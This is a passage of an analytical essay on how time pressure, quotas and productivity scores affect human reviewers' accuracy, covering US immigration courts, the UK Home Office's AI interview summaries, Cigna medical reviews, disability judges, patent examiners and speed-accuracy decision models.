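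A five-minute hearing may be long enough to set a date or ask whether someone has a lawyer. But a judge can also order deportation at such a hearing if the person doesn't appear, which normally ends any asylum claim. A Utah judge with 159 cases in one day read out a dozen names, said the court had properly notified each person, and ordered them all deported.

The share of people missing hearings rose from 20% in January 2025 to 40% in June 2026, according to data that Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman obtained from the nonprofit Mobile Pathways. Monthly deportation orders rose from almost 33,000 to about 79,000. Over the same period, courts cut the notice many people receive from about six months to little more than one month.

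Short notice probably explains part of the increase, but fear of arrest at the courthouse may also have kept people away. In either case, giving the judge more time with the file would not help much. One man in Chicago missed a hearing in Seattle because he had broken both legs in a vehicle accident. He needed more time to tell the court about his injuries, or a way to attend from home.

The Justice Department replied that judges still handle every case fairly and that delays hurt immigrants with valid claims. Delays do hurt these immigrants, and faster courts could help them, but only if judges give their claims a proper hearing before closing the case.

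### Ten minutes per appeal in 2002

People who lose in immigration court can go to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is also part of the Justice Department. Its members traditionally decided cases in panels of three. In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft ordered the Board to clear a backlog of 56,000 cases by the following March. Under his new rules, a single member could decide most appeals and could uphold a judge's ruling without giving reasons.

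The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* found that two Board members had each signed more than 50 decisions on 31 October 2002. Over a nine-hour day without breaks, that is less than 11 minutes per decision. The Justice Department objected that decisions are dated the day the Board mails them, so the members could have decided those cases earlier. But Board members privately acknowledged that some colleagues were deciding as many as 50 cases a day.

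The 11 minutes do not include the work of staff attorneys, who assessed the evidence and proposed a decision before the member saw the case. The member's task was therefore much like approving a machine's output. She could rely on the attorney's reading of the file but could hardly check it in 11 minutes.

The Board rejected 59% of appeals in October 2001 and 86% a year later, so the share of people who won something fell from 41% to 14%. Haste wasn't the only change in that year:

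- From late September 2002, members had to accept a judge's factual findings unless they were "clearly erroneous", as the Department of Justice announced. This makes it harder to overturn a ruling, however long a member spends on it.
- Ashcroft planned to cut the Board from 23 members to 11 and said that productivity would help determine who stayed. Members may also have feared that ruling for immigrants would cost them their jobs.

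The stricter standard can't explain the whole shift, because the Board changed its behaviour months before the standard took effect. Rulings without explanation rose from 9% of decisions in February to 38% in March and more than half by August. Nearly all of the unexplained rulings in August upheld the judge.

At least one of these fast rulings looks like an error that a careful reader could have caught. Prakong Phunta Thanthima, a Thai seamstress freed from a sweatshop in California, missed a court date because the court had sent her notice to the sweatshop, which had closed. The immigration service had her correct address on file. A Board member rejected her appeal in two paragraphs, writing that she should have given the court her address as well. He did not mention that the original form had left the court's address blank.

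Single members continued to rule mostly against immigrants, deciding only 7% of their cases in the immigrant's favour between 2004 and 2006, according to *The Dangers of “Streamlining” Immigration* (Giza, 2018). However, a screening panel chose which cases went to a single member. Single members may therefore have received the weakest appeals, so the 7% doesn't show how three members would have ruled on the same cases.

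### Did the federal courts find more errors?

People who lose before the Board can take their cases to the federal courts. About 5% of the Board's decisions were challenged there before 2002 and about 30% by 2006, according to EOIR's *BIA Restructuring and Streamlining Procedures* (2006). The number of challenges rose from about 125 a month to more than 1,000. EOIR defended the reform by pointing out that the courts still upheld more than 90% of the Board's decisions, much as they had before.

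Although that percentage held steady, the courts rejected a larger share of all Board decisions after the reform. If they rejected 10% of the rulings they reviewed in both periods, for example, they would have rejected about 12 a month before the reform and 100 a month afterwards, a rise from 0.5% to 3% of all Board decisions.

EOIR suggested that people were appealing to the courts more often to delay deportation, because the Board now decided faster. But if most of the additional appeals had been weak, the courts should have upheld a larger share of the Board's decisions than before. That share stayed stable, which suggests that many of the new appeals were about as strong as the old ones. This is some evidence that the Board was making more mistakes, although people may instead have begun appealing mistakes they would previously have accepted.

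The reform halved the backlog, to about 28,000 cases by January 2006. It also moved part of the work to the federal courts, where each case takes more time.

### The Board in 2025 and 2026

The Board is working fast again. EOIR says it completed nearly 46,400 cases in fiscal year 2026, the most in 20 years. A 2019 rule on decisions without opinions remains in effect, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR revives proposed rule on BIA affirmances without opinions*. In February 2026, the government issued new rules that, according to AILA, virtually eliminate the Board's role in hearing appeals.

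The government has also tried to shorten the appeal deadline from 30 days to 10, but courts have partly blocked the change, according to Crosscheck. Fewer appeals would mean fewer chances to discover judges' mistakes, so remand rates could fall even if rulings got worse.

Crosscheck cites an NPR analysis in which the government won about 97% of the cases that the restructured Board posted publicly, up from around 65% historically. The posted cases may not be typical of all appeals, and the Board's membership has changed, so the increase can't be attributed to speed.

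### Does haste cause refusals?

Judges granted more than half of asylum cases earlier in President Biden's term, but the grant rate had fallen to 32% by the time he left office. In June 2026, they denied 94% of cases. Caseloads rose over the same period, but much else changed too.

Many of the judges are new. TRAC counts 279 judges who resigned or lost their jobs in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, equal to 38% of those employed at the end of 2024. Only 43% of the judges who decided asylum cases in 2026 had been serving before President Trump returned to office.

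Turnover can't be the whole explanation either. TRAC also followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the 2021 to 2026 financial years. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of these cases in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points.

Like Frakes and Wasserman's patent study, this comparison follows the same people over time. But as the 130 judges' workload grew, they also faced new policies, different cases and the dismissal of colleagues. Romo (2026), in *Trump effectively ended asylum*, attributes the near-disappearance of asylum to an asylum ban, mass firings and new legal manoeuvres. A judge who worries about losing her job might refuse more claims, however much time she has for each one.

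No study seems to have isolated the effect of time on immigration rulings. Hausman's finding that harsh judges are also fast is only a correlation. Judges may refuse more claims because they hurry, or they may finish quickly because they have already made up their minds. A better study would use events that change a judge's workload but not the kinds of cases she hears or the law. For example, when a judge suddenly leaves, researchers could compare a remaining judge's rulings on similar cases before and after she takes over part of the departing judge's docket.

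### The outcome that takes less work

Without such a study, the best way to predict how faster decisions will change rulings is to compare how much work each outcome requires. A reviewer who runs out of time will tend to choose the outcome she can justify without finishing the review.

| Decision | Quicker outcome | What the alternative requires |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application | Grant | Finding a legal ground for refusal and explaining it |
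| Hearing that the immigrant missed | Deportation order | Rescheduling the case and hearing it later |
| Appeal to the Board in 2002 | Rejection | Identifying the judge's error |
| British asylum claim | Probably a grant | Giving written reasons for refusal |

Full asylum hearings in the United States are harder to classify. The applicant has to prove his claim, so a judge who hasn't found the crucial evidence will probably refuse. One Colombian man in Harlingen submitted more than 1,500 pages, which would take 26 hours to read at 250 words a page and four words a second. But a judge who refuses has to give reasons that will survive an appeal, while a grant may end the case if the government accepts it. Haste should therefore matter most for missed hearings and Board appeals, where the difference in work between outcomes is largest.

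### AI summaries in British asylum cases

Caseworkers at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, make the first decision on asylum claims. Since April 2026 all of them have had an AI tool that summarises the applicant's interview. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. A second tool, which searches and summarises policy information about the applicant's country, reached all caseworkers in July 2025.

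The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the interview tool in two offices. Caseworkers logged their time on 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes (32%) less with the tool, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. The second tool saved 37 minutes per case in a separate pilot.

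The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the summaries. But specialists had read every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot can't show what happens when caseworkers receive those summaries.

After the wider rollout, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries, and 22% failed a first assessment, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, puts the number of failures at 45. At a second stage, 30 of 56 summaries failed. Open Rights Group treats those 30 as 15% of the whole sample, but says the marking procedure is unclear. If the second stage was a recheck of doubtful summaries, 15% is probably the better estimate of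 the failure rate, and it is only modestly higher than the pilot's 9%.

The experts checked only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases between April and July. If the sample was representative, a failure rate of 15 to 22% would mean roughly 10,500 to 15,400 faulty summaries. A faulty summary does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision. The minister told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

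The pilot's time savings don't show that caseworkers break this rule. At the same reading speed, a 50-page transcript takes 52 minutes, so 49 minutes is about enough to read a long transcript once. Caseworkers described the summary as a refresher and may have saved time mainly by rereading less.

But the summaries in the pilot didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. Caseworkers had to search the transcript to check a statement, and had no reason to do so if nothing seemed odd. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the tool had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence that it hadn't, because people often don't notice automation bias in themselves. Applicants can't catch errors in the summaries either, because the Home Office doesn't tell them when it uses AI to summarise their case.

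A Home Office spokesperson said that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and that the department regularly monitors their performance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). A minister confirmed in August that testing of the policy search tool had stopped. When the UN's refugee agency audited the Home Office's asylum interviews in March 2026, the department only partly accepted recommendations on measuring performance and on having a second person review more cases, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

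So far, the tools haven't produced faster decisions overall. Open Rights Group calculates that the monthly average of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing or the mix of claims may explain this better than the tools do. Saving an hour on reading and research also makes little difference to the wait if cases spend most of it in a queue.

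## What do quotas and productivity scores make reviewers do?

Patent examiners, immigration judges and content moderators have all worked under targets for the number of cases they handle. An employer can easily count cases but usually can't tell how carefully a reviewer checked each one. If it rewards only the count, reviewers have a reason to spend less effort on everything else.

### Why counting cases crowds out care

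*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides her effort between several tasks. In the simplest version, she has two tasks, and her employer can't measure her effort on the first, $t_1$, but can measure the results of her effort on the second, $t_2$. The employer pays her a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate $\alpha$ for measured output. She chooses her hours to maximise her pay minus a personal cost, $C(t_1 + t_2)$, which depends only on her total hours, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. Up to a certain number of hours, she is content to work without a bonus and will divide those hours however the employer asks.

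If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage and no bonus. Even a small bonus makes the measured task pay better per hour, so the reviewer moves all her effort to it.

For example, a reviewer at the benefits agency spends $t_1$ hours checking evidence and $t_2$ hours processing decisions, and her day's work is worth $t_1 \times t_2$. She is content to work eight hours, and working $t$ hours costs her $(t-8)^2/2$. If the agency pays a bonus of 2 per hour's worth of processing, she works until the marginal cost of her time reaches 2, at ten hours.

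| Pay | Hours checking | Hours processing | Value of work | Her cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Bonus for processing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Same bonus for both | 5 | 5 | 25 | 2 | 23 |

With a bonus for processing alone, measured output rises from 4 to 10. A manager who saw only that number would conclude that the bonus had more than doubled productivity. The third row is possible only if the agency can also measure checking and pays the same rate for it as for processing. If checking earned 1.9 per hour and processing earned 2, the reviewer would again do no checking.

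Real reviewers are less extreme than those in the model, partly because many of them care about getting decisions right. The model therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. It also applies to the threat of dismissal for a low count, which encourages speed in much the same way as a bonus.

### Four minutes per request at Cigna

Besides signing batches of PxDx denials, Cigna's medical directors reviewed individual requests for treatment. Nurses could approve requests themselves, so the doctors received the cases that a nurse had marked for denial or was unsure about. Debby Day was one of these doctors from 2005 to 2022. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports her account and examines the "productivity dashboards" that Cigna shared with more than 70 of its doctors in early 2022.

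The dashboards gave each type of case a "handle time": four minutes for a prior authorisation, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, but Day and others understood them as limits.

Each doctor also had a percentage score. Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the score, but the journalists found a formula that fits:

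$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of (cases of each type} \times \text{handle time)}}{\text{time worked}}$$

This reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within two percentage points for all but one of the others. A doctor who spent 160 hours a month only on prior authorisations would need to decide 1,680 of them, correctly or not, to score 70%, which leaves at most 5 minutes and 43 seconds for each.

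The doctors could compare their output with their colleagues'. Only a third of Day's peers scored lower than she did in January 2022, and only a quarter in February. She said she was slow because she checked the nurses' files, which contained more and more errors. One nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of a patient's neck, when the injury was to the hip. Another had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's on a request for an epilepsy evaluation. Doctors earned no extra credit for correcting such mistakes.

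In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median, and warned that she could lose her job. She refused to change how she worked and complained to human resources, without success. She became depressed, took a partial leave in 2021 and retired in late spring 2022.

Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said it expects thorough, independent reviews. It said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing and not to evaluate doctors, but later added that managers might use it to discuss an outlier's performance. It also denied that doctors' pay depended on denials or handle times. But Day's boss had written in 2019 that "transaction volume" was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Both statements could be literally true, but there is little difference between rewarding volume and rewarding handle times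 if the score multiplies the two.

The two sides also disagree about whether it was quicker to approve or deny a case. Cigna argued that doctors in a hurry would approve everything, because a denial requires a closer review and a letter. Day and another former medical director said that nurses had already drafted the denial, so a doctor could just paste it in, which they called "click and close". The doctors' account seems more plausible for these cases, because most easy approvals never reached the doctors, and overruling a nurse meant finding out why the nurse was wrong.

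Emails and a recorded call support Day's account of the pressure. They don't show how many denials were wrong, and Day said nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned doctors' decisions. She kept checking despite her score, which doesn't fit the model. But a score can lower quality even if nobody changes how they work, because the slow and careful reviewers may leave.

### 500 to 700 disability decisions a year

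The Social Security Administration (SSA) employs judges to hear appeals from people it has refused disability benefits. In October 2007 its chief judge asked each of them to issue 500 to 700 "legally sufficient" decisions a year. Immigration judges later received 700 as a minimum. A judge who works 230 eight-hour days a year and decides 500 cases has at most 3 hours 41 minutes for each.

GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) found no record of how SSA had chosen its case targets for judges. Officials said most judges were already deciding at least 500 cases, but GAO found that only 43% did so in 2007. The average case file has since grown fivefold. In six hearing offices, 47 of the 54 judges who answered GAO's survey said the target was too high. In Federal Times' *Set up to fail* (2021), the judges' union complained that GAO itself should have timed the work. A study the union commissioned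 in 2015 relied on answers from only 31 judges.

A refusal takes a judge longer to write than an approval because the applicant can appeal it. Randall Frye, then the union's president, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that when goals are too high, "the easy way out is to pay the case". The union sued in 2013, arguing that the target was really a quota and that it interfered with judges' independence by pushing them to award more benefits.

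The judges' union lost its case over the target in *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin* (Posner, 2015), an appeal court's opinion. Posner assumed for the sake of argument that the target was a quota. He compared the judges to a worker who removes bones from chickens on a conveyor belt. If the belt speeds up, the worker will leave more bones in, but nobody has interfered with his independence. Posner concluded that the law the judges relied on did not cover unintended side effects of a genuine production quota. He allowed that an extreme rule, such as a 15-minute limit on hearings, might violate the right to a fair process. The court did not decide whether the target had led to wrong awards.

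The best evidence on how quotas and productivity scores affect reviewers is the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014). It covers 44 judges who, in at least two years between 2007 and 2013, completed 700 or more cases and awarded benefits at least 85% of the time. The auditors sampled 275 of these judges' awards and sent the 216 doubtful ones to SSA's quality reviewers, who would have reversed five and returned 108 to the judge for a new decision.

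From this the auditors estimated that 38 of the 275 awards (14%) were wrong. At that rate, the 44 judges would have made about 24,900 wrong awards out of 180,000, costing $2 billion. Only five of the 38 were outright reversals. The auditors added 29 by assuming that about 27% of the returned cases would end in refusal, as in an earlier review, and four for files with missing information.

In a 2011 check of awards, SSA's reviewers returned 32% of those made by the 44 judges, compared with 17% for all judges. About 9% of the 44 judges' awards ended in refusal or dismissal, compared with 4% overall. These judges did make weaker awards, but the auditors had selected them for high award rates as well as speed. Separating the effects of the two would require a comparison with fast judges who had ordinary award rates.

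Later figures suggest that speed isn't the main reason award rates differ. According to SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judge Trends*, total decisions fell by 48% between the 2018 and 2022 financial years, while the number of judges fell by 25%. The average judge decided about 30% fewer cases, yet the average award rate stayed between about 52% and 54%. The pandemic disrupted hearings in those years, which makes the comparison less reliable. Haste may also matter mostly when judges work extremely fast. One judge completed 3,620 cases in 2010, according to SSA Office of the Inspector General (2017), which leaves about half an hour for each.

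SSA told GAO in 2024 that it still considered the target reasonable. The agency wasn't holding judges to it because most of them had too few cases to reach it.

### Decisions made on the last day

A quota also affects when people work. American patent examiners have to meet theirs every two weeks. In *Procrastination in the Workplace*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) studied nearly two million applications and found that examiners completed about half of their first decisions on the last day of the quota period. An even spread over ten working days would have put 10% on that day.

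Patent examiners approved far fewer applications in first decisions made near the deadline. A first rejection isn't final, so an examiner who issues a quick "shotgun" rejection meets her quota and can examine the application properly later, but she can't easily correct a hasty grant. The drop in approvals can therefore be consistent with the finding that examiners with less time grant more patents.

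In *Procrastination at the Patent Office?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) acknowledge that bunching alone doesn't prove that examiners rush. An examiner might work steadily and submit everything at the end. But steady work wouldn't explain why first decisions near the deadline were much harsher. Bunching also increased as soon as examiners began working from home, with less supervision.

The 2016 study followed applications through later rounds to assess the effect on quality. Applicants overcame the shotgun rejections, and examiners eventually gave these applications nearly as much scrutiny as others. The main harm was delay, and the extra rounds may have caused up to 17% of the growth in the patent office's backlog.

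In 2011 the office added an incentive based on the average time examiners took to complete reviews. The worry was that examiners would no longer be free to take extra time on a hard application and make it up before the deadline. Frakes and Wasserman (2024) examined the results in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Deadline Effects on Productivity* (2024), last-day completions fell by about half, applications moved through the office faster, and the excess of first rejections near deadlines almost disappeared.

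Frakes and Wasserman measured quality by comparing American and European patent decisions on the same inventions. The two offices agreed as often after the reform as before. This is good evidence that an organisation can speed up decisions without making them worse, although agreement with Europe is too crude a measure to detect a small decline. The gain came from changing when examiners did the work, so it doesn't show that they could do the work equally well in fewer hours.

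### The case for quotas

Long waits do harm too, and a reviewer who spends an extra hour on one case makes everyone behind it wait longer. More than a million cases were waiting for an SSA judge in 2016. GAO reports that 1.2% of people who appealed a benefit refusal between 2008 and 2019 died before a final decision. Between 2014 and 2019, 1.3% went bankrupt while waiting. Faster decisions wouldn't have prevented all of these deaths and bankruptcies, but those who qualified would have had the money sooner.

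Slow reviewers aren't necessarily careful, either. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covers the 2023 financial year, when judges had no minimum number of cases to complete and averaged 301. A judge in Las Vegas and another in Dallas each issued only 160 decisions. The Las Vegas judge awarded benefits in 6% of them and the Dallas judge in 88%, although their offices averaged 57% and 58%.

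If the two judges had similar cases, they would have disagreed about at least 82% of them, so at least one judge would have been wrong in 41% or more of their cases. Yet for most of the 24 judges in the report, SSA's Appeals Council upheld over 70% of the decisions it reviewed. This is possible because the council mainly checks whether substantial evidence supports a decision, and in a close case the evidence may support either outcome.

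Output can also rise if other people take over part of the work. In 2018 and 2019, SSA hired almost 700 staff to draft decisions, and by 2019, 81% of its full-time judges were completing at least 500 cases a year. Having staff do the drafting could leave judges as much time as before to weigh the evidence, but GAO did not examine whether quality changed.

### Counting errors as well as cases

One remedy is to measure quality too, as platforms do with moderators' accuracy scores. SSA gave its judges a tool that shows their output and the share of their decisions that the Appeals Council upheld. But people who win have little reason to appeal, so appeals reveal few wrong awards, and a judge who granted every doubtful claim could look both fast and accurate.

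SSA fills this gap by randomly checking awards before payment, which is how it discovered the 32% return rate. In 2012, it also began limiting judges to 1,200 new cases a year, and by 2014 it had lowered the limit to 840. At 840 cases, a full-time judge has about 2 hours 11 minutes for each and gains nothing by going faster. The number of judges with both very high output and very high award rates fell from 32 in 2009 to 20 in 2011, before these limits, and then to seven in 2013. The limits may have contributed to the later fall, but some of those judges had also left or received extra scrutiny.

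Counting errors in a reviewer's score encourages careful review only if the penalty for errors outweighs the reward for speed. Suppose a careful review takes six minutes and catches every error, while a quick one takes two minutes and misses three errors per 100 cases. In ten hours, the quick reviewer completes 200 more cases than the careful one and misses nine errors. If auditors check 5% of cases, they will find 0.45 of those errors on average. Each error they find would have to cancel the credit for about 444 cases for the two reviewers to score equally. If auditors checked half of all cases, the penalty would have to be about 44 cases.

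Where errors are too hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the job so that one person does the easily measured work and another does the rest. An agency could, for instance, set output targets for the staff who assemble files but not for the judges who weigh the evidence. It could also do without individual targets. GAO found that the three American agencies with the most benefit judges after SSA all set goals for the organisation but no case quotas for individual judges. Officials at one of them, the Department of Labor, called individual targets unrealistic because their judges' cases vary so much.

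## How does accuracy grow with time spent on a case?

A quota fixes how much time a reviewer has for an average case, regardless of how much the case needs. Since 1911, psychologists have studied how the accuracy of choices depends on time, mostly with tasks that take about a second. In their experiments, accuracy stays at chance for a while, climbs quickly and then levels off. It is less certain that the same curve describes someone reading a file, but reading speed alone limits what a reviewer can learn in 20 seconds.

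### What sensitivity measures

Sensitivity (d′) combines a reviewer's catch rate with her false overturn rate. If she catches 50% of wrong outputs and overturns 16% of correct ones, her d′ is 1. If she becomes more suspicious, she might catch 84% of wrong outputs and overturn 50% of correct ones. Her d′ is still 1, because she overturns more cases of both kinds without telling them apart any better.

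### The speed-accuracy curve

Researchers often describe how sensitivity grows with time $t$ using a formula that *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits to the psychologist Wickelgren:

$$d'(t) = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\right) \text{ for } t > \delta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

- $\delta$ is the time floor. Before it, the judge has no useful information and $d'$ is zero.
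- $\beta$ is the rate at which sensitivity climbs after the floor. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, a language study that uses the same curve, notes that sensitivity reaches about 63% of its maximum at a time of $\delta + 1/\beta$.
- $\lambda$ is the ceiling, which sensitivity approaches as time becomes unlimited.

Suppose a reviewer at the benefits agency has a floor of 30 seconds, a rate of one per minute and a ceiling of 3. If she always overturns 2% of correct outputs, her catch rate grows like this:

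| Review time | d′ | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 0 | 2% |
| 45 seconds | 0.7 | 8% |
| 60 seconds | 1.2 | 19% |
| 90 seconds | 1.9 | 44% |
| 150 seconds | 2.6 | 71% |
| 210 seconds | 2.9 | 79% |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 83% |

The reviewer's sensitivity would stay at zero for the first 30 seconds, then rise steeply and level off towards 3. An extra minute raises her catch rate by 27 percentage points if she already has 90 seconds, but by only 8 if she has 150 seconds.

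The floor, the minimum time a review needs to catch anything, affects how an organisation should divide scarce time. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts, assumes that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially from the first moment of review, so even a five-second look has some value. That assumption isn't based on measurements of reviewers. With a floor of 30 seconds, spending ten seconds on each of six cases achieves nothing, while spending the whole minute on one might catch an error.

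The curve could also be used to set $L$, the review time per case in Naito's queue condition, which an agency could otherwise choose for its own convenience. If the agency had to state the sensitivity it wanted, it could read the required time from a measured curve. The reviewer in the hypothetical audit had a d′ of 2.3, which takes about two minutes to reach on the curve above. Raising her catch rate from 60% to 77% would take another 75 seconds per case.

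More time doesn't help if the ceiling is zero, as it was for wrongly marked men in the Israeli officer's voice check.

### How drift diffusion works

The curve describes how sensitivity grows but doesn't explain why. A leading explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a judge adds up noisy evidence until she has enough to decide:

1. She starts at zero, favouring neither answer.
2. Each moment brings a little more evidence. On average, this moves her total towards the correct answer at a speed $v$, called the drift, which is higher for easier cases.
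3. Random noise of size $s$ also pushes the total up and down, sometimes in the wrong direction.
4. When the total reaches $+a$ she gives one answer, and when it reaches $-a$ she gives the other. She makes an error if the noise carries her to the wrong boundary.

A careful judge sets the boundaries further from zero. She takes longer to reach them, which gives the noise more time to cancel out. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give these formulas, here with different letters:

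$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/s^2}} \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right)$$

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If $v$ and $s$ are both 1 and time is in seconds, the results are:

| Boundary, $a$ | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 seconds |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |

Lowering the boundary from 1 to 0.5 cuts the decision time by 70% and raises the error rate from 12% to 27%. If the next case appears immediately, decisions per hour more than triple, and correct decisions per hour increase by a factor of 2.7.

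Bogacz and colleagues prove that one boundary, meaning the amount of evidence a person requires before deciding, gives the most correct answers per unit of time. In *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, a review of more than a century of research, Heitz (2014) explains that this boundary is lower when the next trial comes quickly. In experiments, many people become faster and less accurate when the gap between trials is short. A reviewer with a full queue has no gap between cases. Her errors harm applicants, so her haste is harder to justify than that of a participant who only loses a point.

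These formulas assume that the judge decides when to stop. If somebody else stops her after a fixed time $T$, her accuracy in the same model is $\Phi(v\sqrt{T}/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With 0.76 seconds for every case, she would be right 81% of the time instead of 88%. When she can choose, she stops early on cases where the evidence is clear and has more time for the doubtful ones. A fixed limit on each case should therefore reduce accuracy more than an average target of the same length, such as the one American patent examiners have.

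In the simple model, accuracy approaches 100% as the boundaries move outwards. But extended versions let the drift vary from case to case, so that in some cases the evidence points the wrong way. A convincing forged payslip might be such a case, where the reviewer becomes surer that it is genuine the longer she looks at it.

### The classic experiments

According to Heitz, Henmon first showed in 1911 that the accuracy of a choice varies with the time it takes. He asked people which of two lines was longer, grouped their answers by response time and found an orderly relationship.

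People in a hurry might guess some of the time and decide carefully the rest. Average accuracy would then rise with average time, even if a slightly longer look never improved any single decision. In 1973 Reed tested this idea by making people wait for a signal before they answered, which prevented early guesses, and found that accuracy still depended on time. Many later researchers have used this method, varying the delay before the signal and usually accepting only answers that come within 300 milliseconds of it.

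People do sometimes guess, though. When Swensson asked people which of two rectangles was longer, they switched between fast guesses and careful answers if the difference was obvious. The benefits reviewer who approves most of her cases in batches is doing something similar, so her mean of 75 seconds is a poor guide to where she is on the curve.

Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, tested the model on students who pressed a key to show whether dots were moving left or right. In the hardest condition, where only 5% of the dots moved together, students were right 58% of the time. When half the dots moved together, students were right 94% of the time and answered about a tenth of a second faster. The model could fit these results by changing only the drift rate, which is the average rate at which evidence accumulates.

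In a second experiment, Ratcliff and McKoon told students to be either fast or accurate. The accuracy instructions added 120 to 200 milliseconds to median response times but raised accuracy by at most six percentage points. In the fitted model, the boundaries were about 40% further apart under the accuracy instructions. The students seem to have been near the flat part of the curve, where extra time adds little accuracy.

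A third experiment is especially relevant to review queues, where most outputs are usually correct. Students knew that the dots would move in one direction on 75% of the trials in a block. They were faster and more accurate when the dots moved that way, and slower and less accurate when they didn't. In the model, their starting point had shifted toward the boundary for the common answer, to about a third of the way from that boundary to the other.

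Suppose the judge with a boundary of 1 shifted her starting point that far towards "approve". Her catch rate would fall from 88% to 75% and her false overturn rate from 12% to 5%. Her d′ would only fall from 2.4 to 2.3, so you can't conclude from a low catch rate alone that a reviewer has become worse at telling cases apart.

People also differ in how quickly their accuracy improves with more time. Heitz describes an experiment he ran with Engle, in which people had between 200 and 700 milliseconds to identify a letter among distracting ones. People with high and low working memory capacity began to do better than chance at about the same time and appeared to reach the same maximum accuracy, but those with high capacity improved faster. An employer who tested two such reviewers only with generous deadlines would miss this difference.

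An organisation's records may not show that extra review time improves accuracy, even if it does. In the first dot experiment, wrong answers took slightly longer than right ones. Hard cases can produce this pattern because they take longer and lead to more mistakes. An auditor who found this pattern in a review log might wrongly conclude that extra time was useless or even harmful.

### From one second to a whole file

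The formulas probably don't apply directly to reading a file. Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the diffusion model only for single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two-choice decisions*, likewise said it was used mainly for tasks that typically take under a second.

*An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* (Boag, Innes and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard evidence-accumulation models assume one uninterrupted decision based on unchanging evidence. But a reviewer's evidence keeps changing as she turns pages, goes back and chooses what to look at next. The guide also cites findings that time pressure changes both the drift (how fast evidence accumulates) and the boundary (how much evidence is needed to decide). Hurried people may therefore take in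 evidence differently, as well as stopping sooner.

*Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fitted a curve of nearly the same shape to results from somewhat longer tasks, with time limits between 0.7 and 4.2 seconds, though a person can read only about 17 words in 4.2 seconds.

A file also differs from a screen of dots in that an error may be in just one place, and the reviewer may have no evidence of it until she gets there. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere and she reads straight through, her chance of catching it rises linearly with the share of the file she has read.

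Lijo found something similar when testing an AI model as a reviewer of AI drafts containing seeded errors, which are mistakes planted to test whether a reviewer catches them. The model could look up one line of a company's financial statement at a time. It caught none of the errors without look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. After the first look-up, each additional one added an average of eight or nine percentage points. The first helped more because the model picked the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would. Human reviewers also have to check the right line, though they may choose less well or misread what they find.

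There is less evidence on people reading text. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of texts written under two conditions and picked the one that seemed more human. The fastest quarter of answers, which took less than 10.6 seconds, were split almost evenly between the conditions, while slower answers leaned towards one of them. This is consistent with judges needing at least around ten seconds for the task, but judges who cared more may have read for longer and noticed more. The overall preference was also weak, at 54% to 46%.

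### Building a floor for documents

For documents, it is more useful to estimate the floor from the steps of the task. The reviewer opens the file, reads as far as the first passage that could reveal an error, compares it with the rule and decides:

$$\delta = t_{\text{open}} + \frac{w}{r} + t_{\text{compare}} + t_{\text{decide}}$$

Here $w$ is the number of words she reads before she has that evidence, and $r$ is her reading speed.

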